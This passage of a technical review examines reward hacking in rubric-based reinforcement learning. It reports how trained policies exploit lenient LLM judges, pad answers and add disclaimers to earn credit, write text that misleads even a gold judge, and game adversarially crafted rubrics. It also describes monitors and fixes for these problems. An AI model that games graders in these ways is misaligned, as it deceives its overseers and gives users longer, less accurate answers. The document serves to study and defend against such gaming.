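| Explains how Grade lost control of his company | 3 | fail, pass | 3 |
| Gives a reason why some films lost money | 2 | fail, pass | 0 |
| Describes how he worked with a director | 1 | fail, pass | 1 |
| Names two successful films | 2 | pass, pass | 0 |

The first three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 6. The panel unanimously rejects only the second, which has a weight of 2, so the exploitation rate is 2/6, or 33%. The fourth may also be a mistake, but it doesn't count because it isn't new. If two rejections were enough, the third criterion would count too and the rate would be 50%, so the unanimity rule gives a cautious estimate.

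The next table compares the judges' accuracy before training with the exploitation rate during training.

| Training judge and field | Agreement with the panel's majority | Criteria wrongly passed | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | 10% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | 20% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92% | 5% | 15 to 21% |
| Strong, science | 92% | 6% | 19 to 28% |

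A judge can look fairly accurate before training and still be wrong about most of the criteria it newly credits during training. In science, the weak judge wrongly passed only a fifth of all criteria, but the panel rejected nearly two thirds of the criteria the judge had newly credited at the first measurement.

The share of new credits that are false can rise just because real improvement slows, even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more often. For example, if false credits stay at 39 while genuine ones fall from 61 to 21, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. In this experiment, however, the weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so false credits were also accumulating.

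Training with the weak judge improved the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, which used its own rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weak judge's policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss calculated from their published scores is about a fifth.

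Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel but exploited the judge's mistakes no less often. Under the weak judge, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The results for the strong judge are harder to interpret. On about 3,200 expert verdicts per field, the strong judge and the individual panel judges agreed with the experts about equally well, with macro F1 scores of about 80. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the strong judge's "exploited" credits may therefore be cases where it was right and the panel was wrong. The large difference between the weak and strong judges is more convincing, although each setting had only one training run.

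### Which mistakes earned credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three groups. GPT-5.4 described why each mistake happened, and a smaller model classified the descriptions. The examples below apply the groups to the Lew Grade question.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks who took over Grade's company and how, but the report only names the buyer |
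| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The report says a film lost money, and the judge infers the reason that the criterion asks for |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks how Grade worked with a director, but the report only discusses their film |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind's share of the total hardly varied between judges, fields or stages of training. The policy mostly got more credit from the same kinds of mistake.

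The judges' prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so splitting multi-part criteria into separate items would probably work better than repeating the instruction. Splitting would help less with loose matching, which can happen even when a criterion has only one part.

### From short answers to research reports

In this experiment, the policy wrote answers of at most 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) without searching the web. Many research reports are several times that long and cite dozens of sources, so the percentages don't apply to them directly.

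The three kinds of mistake probably carry over, because a judge with a checklist still has to decide whether a text meets each criterion. A long report also contains more passages that almost meet a criterion, so the judge has more chances to wrongly mark it as met.

Research agents have shown reward hacking in training. Zhu and colleagues report that reward hacking was more severe, and training collapsed sooner, in agents that plan their work in advance than in those that decide one step at a time. During training, Shao and colleagues added criteria that penalise faults, partly to guard against reward hacking.

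DR Tulu's gains on benchmarks with Gemini judges show that a cheap training judge doesn't always ruin training. The agent's specific, search-based criteria may have made loose matching harder. None of these teams measured how often models exploited the judge when writing research reports, so it isn't known how quickly that rate would rise.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons at length before giving a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general chat requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality (the "gold judge") and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some reasoned first and others gave a score immediately. They then used each judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

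The table shows how closely five of the judges matched the gold judge before policy training (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the gold judge's scores for the policies.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, not shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
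| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges all showed severe reward hacking by the end, whatever the judge's size. Larger judges delayed it and usually allowed a higher peak. Neither rubrics written by the gold judge nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it. Agreement before training was a poor predictor of the outcome, since the 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table but the policy trained with it got high gold scores.

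When the researchers read the policies' answers, they found that the policies had learned to get those high scores by misleading the gold judge instead of helping the user. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt to target this behaviour didn't solve the problem.

The same text also misled a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way with those from a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Testing with a different judge therefore can't rule out reward hacking, because both judges may share a weakness.

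These results also give reason to doubt the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which was the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its exploitation rate stayed flat, but the run lasted fewer than 500 steps, and the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment began to improve rapidly only after about 700 to 1,000. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the two experiments used different training settings and scoring methods, but a flat rate in a short run doesn't show that the judge would resist exploitation in a longer one.

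When problems have known answers, researchers can measure how far a model exploits its judge without needing a reference judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with judges that never saw the correct answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

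Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, more accurate judges generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers they accepted were fluent solutions with a single mistake, including one in which only the final addition was wrong. A research report with one false link in an otherwise sound argument could mislead a judge in a similar way.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

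In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking starts or which bias caused it. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), the setup behind the planted bonuses described earlier, so they could observe both. The policy receives only the total score, but the researchers record the normal grade and the bonus separately. They count hacking as having started when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature that earns it both pass set thresholds.

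The experiments used instruction-following and medical questions. The next table shows when hacking began in the six runs where the policy exploited the bonus. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
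| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking began later when the feature was more common in poor answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on real quality then discourages the feature and delays its spread. The rank correlation between the odds ratio and the step at which hacking began is −0.83, but six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

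Once hacking began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bonus. A developer who checks every 200 steps could miss most of that change.

The damage also depended on which bias was planted. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. With a bonus for particular words, it scored 44.4 after training, and with a bonus for self-praise, 36.1. A biased reward can therefore reduce the benefit of training or leave the model worse than before training.

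### Finding hacking in the training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking. It reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, hypothesises what the policy is exploiting, and then looks for the step where the behaviour began.

The best version of the search agent found hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. General coding agents also found it in all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which judged 16 evenly spaced checkpoints separately, missed the hacking in three runs, and access to the scores didn't help. The search agent cost about $0.05 per run and the simpler monitor about $0.003, so either would add almost nothing to the cost of training.

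The test contained only runs with hacking, so it could not measure false alarms. A detector that flagged every run would also have missed none. Each run had just one planted bias, but a real judge may have several weaker ones that are harder to separate. Research reports would also make the logs much longer, which would raise the cost.

### Comparing the training judge with a panel

The most direct warning sign that a model is exploiting its training judge is that the judge's scores keep rising while a stronger judge's scores level off or fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked this in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers every 20 steps. For the largest model on medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step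 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

The size of the gap matters less than its direction, because constant leniency can't make one score rise while the other falls.

Yang and colleagues used Claude only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Checking 300 research reports with three judges at each of 20 checkpoints would take 18,000 grades. At the earlier price of $0.13 per grade, this would cost about $2,300, compared with about $16,000 for grading the whole training run. The policy would also have to research and write 6,000 extra reports.

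A panel can miss text that misleads all its members, as the experiments with reasoning judges show. A panel that uses the training rubric will also miss problems the rubric leaves out.

A check that takes less work is to track each part of the score separately. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some dimensions of quality consistently decline as the total rubric score rises. For research reports, a developer could watch for readability falling while comprehensiveness and the total score rise. This needs no extra grades if the judge already scores each dimension, but the decline won't show up if the judge is wrong about readability.

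### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric and have it write an answer. They then measure how likely the policy would be to write that same answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. The self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the policy gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is $\log(0.40/0.50)=-0.22$. If the second probability later rises to 0.46, the gap shrinks to −0.08. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

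The gap can reveal hacking because a policy given the rubric writes answers to meet its criteria, regardless of what the training judge mistakenly accepts. In medicine, the panel scored these answers 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.25 to 0.38 for the policy's ordinary answers under the weak judge. If training makes the ordinary answers less like the ones written with the rubric, the policy has probably started to learn something other than the rubric.

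Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. This is limited evidence, because any two measures that improve early in training and then level off will correlate highly. The timing of the peak is more useful. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

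In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. Stopping at the gap's peak was therefore better, but the benefit was modest.

The method reduces the need for judges, but the model still has to write many answers. Mahmoud and colleagues generated 3,000 per checkpoint, ten for each of 300 questions. Generating that many research reports could take tens of thousands of web searches per checkpoint. A report's wording also depends on the pages the agent finds, so both probabilities would have to be measured with the same search results. If the rubric changes during training, as it does for DR Tulu, the gap may change even when the policy doesn't.

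The gap also doesn't show which mistake the policy is exploiting. And because answers written with the rubric are the target, the gap can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

### Stopping early or varying the reward

Once a warning sign appears, the simplest response is to stop training and keep an earlier version of the policy. Yang and colleagues also tested a way to delay the damage. At each step, they randomly left out some of the rubric's criteria, so a shortcut that satisfied one criterion didn't earn credit every time. They scored all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria to keep the scores comparable.

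For the largest model, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. But the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so this did not prevent hacking. Ordinary training peaked at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, so stopping it at the right time would have worked better than leaving out criteria. However, the training judge's score did not show when to stop.

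## What happens when the judge is accurate but the rubric is incomplete?

Training can make reports worse even if the judge marks every criterion correctly. A policy can earn full marks while inventing facts or making the answer hard to find, as long as no criterion penalises those faults.

### A padded report with full marks

Suppose a rubric for the Lew Grade question consists entirely of presence criteria, which reward a report for containing something.

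| Criterion | Weight | Short report | Padded report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how Grade lost control of his company | 3 | yes | yes |
| Gives a reason why some of his films lost money | 2 | yes | yes |
| Describes how he worked with a director | 1 | yes | yes |
| Names two of his successful films | 1 | no | yes |
| Score | | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The short report is accurate and 2,000 words long. The padded report is 7,000 words long, contains an invented quotation from Grade, gives the wrong year for the takeover and spends several pages on other studios. All eight of the judge's verdicts are correct, but training would favour the padded report.

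An absence criterion penalises a report for a particular fault. The developer could add one against invented quotations, but the next report might contain an invented budget instead. A fairly short list can cover the main contents of a good report but not every fault a report could have, because even a single fact, such as the year of the takeover, can be wrong in many ways.

A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" would cover every factual error, but the judge can't check it from the report alone. Long reports would also nearly always fail it. If each report makes 200 claims and 2% of claims are false, independently of one another, then about 87% of the time all eight reports in a group will contain an error, and the criterion will add nothing to the advantages.

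### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy they had trained with their strong judge. The three judges on their reference panel compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it.

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 questions, and the winner was the same on only 28% of those. The next table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

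| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics gave the policy little reward for avoiding these losses. When a language model sorted their 12,956 criteria, presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given these weights, the first change added about 13 points out of 100 to the score and the second subtracted less than 0.2. Failing every absence criterion would have lowered the score by only 4.4 points.

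The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add a disclaimer to almost any answer without additional medical knowledge.

The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and a patient reading them would encounter more false claims. The policy probably made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Within the same question, success on presence criteria correlated at 0.44 with the number of claims and 0.20 with the number of false claims, but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

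A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall rating. Across the four main runs, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and the rating in science fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

### Limits of the comparison

The link between the rubric's imbalance and the lower ratings is only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on the same rubrics with more penalties, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also trained only once per setting, and no human graders gave an overall verdict.

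The supposedly rubric-free prompt included criteria. It listed the five specific qualities in the table, and judges were told to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The factual score also depended on the number of errors, regardless of length, so a research report with 196 correct claims out of 200 would get about 3 out of 7. Part of the reversal may therefore come from the prompt.

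On HealthBench questions, judges who didn't see the rubrics rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall than the untrained model, and preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions with clear winners. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria hold 22.5% of the weight. But the rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the judges didn't see them and the policy never trained on them. A likelier reason is that the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8.

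*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides stronger evidence for the reversal in medicine, with three training runs and a standard written by physicians. Rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote and a language model applied, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in the text.

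The same paper gives reason to doubt that judges without a rubric can serve as a general standard. The table shows how often two such judges preferred the untrained model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, whether training appears to have helped or harmed the model depends on the judge. In the RACE study of research reports, the judge agreed with experts less often when it had no criteria. A conflict between judging with and without a rubric is therefore a good reason to inspect the reports, but it doesn't prove that the judge without the rubric is right.

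### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly blames the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missing decision with easy extras. Its alternative puts related criteria into groups and gives credit only when an answer meets the whole group:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the takeover and the reason for the losses formed one group in the Lew Grade rubric, a report that omitted the reason would lose 5 of the 7 points instead of 2.

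Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Halving the maximum answer length raised it only to 27.1. How the criteria are summed clearly matters, but grouping them recovered only about a third of the 28-point loss, so missing criteria could still account for much of the rest.

Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score worked about as well as grouping, at 36.7. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a judge that gives an overall score can also penalize faults that the checklist omits.

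The paper's full method, ProRubric, adds a failure clause to each group, such as one that cancels the credit if the answer delays urgent care. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to medical answers raised the ordinary rubric reward by 0.3 points and lowered ProRubric's by 5.8. The benefit in training was less certain, because removing the clauses lowered the physician score from 36.8 to 34.5, a drop similar in size to the variation between runs.

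ProRubric scored slightly below the ordinary rubric reward on ResearchQA's academic questions, at 61.1 against 62.9 with the smaller model. Breadth is part of the goal for these questions, as it is for many research reports, so strict grouping could discourage useful coverage.

### Rubrics under attack

A generated rubric can also contain a criterion that rewards a bad answer outright. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested eleven rubric-writing models on questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer. Each test had four steps:

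1. A model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. Claude Opus 5 read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly, which served as the attack.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the rubric to score the attack and a fixed honest answer.
4. Claude Opus 5 checked the attack against a hidden list of permitted and prohibited claims, called a certificate.

The rubric failed if the attack broke the certificate's rules and still scored at least as high as the honest answer. In one case, the question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials, but the rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", treating the lack of evidence as proof that the drug doesn't work. The attack scored 100 and the honest answer scored 36.

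Rubrics failed on 8 to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote them. They failed on 36 to 98% of 45 harder questions, which the researchers chose because earlier rubrics had often failed on them. Rubrics built from the certificates never failed on these 45, but the check used the same certificates, which favoured those rubrics.

More specific criteria didn't reliably help. A generic rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard questions, and seven of the eleven models did worse than that. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can show an attacker exactly which false claim to make.

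Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of evidence and penalise overclaiming helped somewhat. The failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, but only the drop for Sonnet 5 was too large to be easily explained by chance.

These rates depend heavily on which model checks the attacks. For the same 45 attacks and scores, the failure rate was 33%, 76% and 67% with three different checkers. The attacks are also harsher than ordinary use. When Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 questions without seeing the rubric, at least one answer was honest on 13 questions, and an honest answer scored highest on all 13. Training probably falls between these two cases, since the policy doesn't read the rubric but many updates push it towards whatever scores well.

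Rubrics written by three Claude models failed on 52 to 60% of questions with too little evidence and 16 to 24% of those with conflicting sources. This is a concern for research reports because research agents often face both situations.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Of the fixes for incomplete rubrics discussed here, only DR Tulu's evolving rubrics were tested on research reports. The others were tested on chat, medical and science questions that models answered without a web search.

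In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use attacks to improve a rubric before training begins. In their method, RubricArmor, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. A second judge confirms the fault, and another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit. A reviewer then checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

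For example, if a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that does so but also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The fix is to add a check on Paris's location.

Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. In one test, repair increased the average number of criteria only from 4.4 to 4.7. When the model only described possible faults instead of writing an actual faulty answer, accuracy was 71.7%.

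The repaired rubrics also worked well as rewards. Policies trained with them on 2,000 chat requests did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% to 18.2% after training with unrepaired rubrics, and to 24.3% after training with repaired ones.

RubricArmor would be harder to apply to research reports, because each attack would be a long document with plausible sources and the second judge would have to recognise its fault. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges often scored a report no lower when it contained a planted error. If the second judge reports a fault that isn't there, the repaired rubric could also penalise good reports.

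### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria throughout training, as DR Tulu does. For each question, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version in each pair. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria, then removes duplicates.

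Suppose a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers that mention this get the same score, even if one adds irrelevant chemistry. Comparing them can produce a criterion that penalizes the irrelevant material.

Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on how far missing criteria can distort an update:

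$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the average update with a complete rubric, $g_R$ is the update with the existing one, and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the largest possible error, but the actual error may not fall. The formula assumes that the judge marks correctly and that every criterion in the rubric belongs there.

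The next table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model after training with different rewards. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, tests chat answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judge score, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written rubrics plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
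| Human-written rubrics plus criteria added in training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Much of the 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers, since the gain shrinks to 2.4 points when scores are adjusted for length. On the length-adjusted scores, fixed general criteria did about as well as the new ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a science exam with known answers, the new criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1%, a gain of about four questions.

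### Why dropping criteria can't fill the gaps

Rubric dropout, which Yang and colleagues used to limit exploitation of the training judge, changes which criteria count at each step but doesn't add any. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being left out, the average advantage before dividing by the standard deviation is

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(m)]=(1-f)\,u_i$$

where $u_i$ is answer $i$'s advantage under the full rubric and $m$ is the random choice of criteria. On average, every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the policy still has no reason to avoid an unlisted fault. The method mainly adds noise to the rewards of answers that depend on a single criterion.

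For the largest model on medical questions, dropping 20 to 50% of the rubric's criteria gave better results late in training than dropping none, but dropping 60% gave worse results. Dropping similarly worded criteria together raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, though mostly in single runs. These tests used criteria that the policy hadn't trained on, so dropout may help with some qualities the rubric doesn't list. But HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward what an answer includes, so it is a weak test of whether the policy avoids faults.

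### Penalties and overall comparisons

A penalty has to outweigh the credit that padding earns. In the Lew Grade example, a penalty of 1 for misdating the takeover would only tie the padded report with the short one at 0.86, while a penalty of 2 would put the short report ahead. Penalties are most practical for faults that recur, such as the irrelevant code in one of DR Tulu's experiments, because the developer can describe those faults precisely.

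Comparing reports as a whole can help find faults that the rubric omits. At each checkpoint, a developer could show judges a new report and one by the starting policy, in both orders and without the rubric. With 300 questions and three judges, this would take 1,800 comparisons per checkpoint, or about $230 at the earlier price of $0.13 per call. If the rubric score keeps rising while the judges increasingly prefer the starting policy's reports, experts could read some of the disputed pairs and write the missing criteria.

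None of these studies trained a policy on a checklist score combined with such a comparison. Adding the comparison to the reward would penalise some faults that the checklist omits, but it would also give the policy another set of judge biases to exploit.
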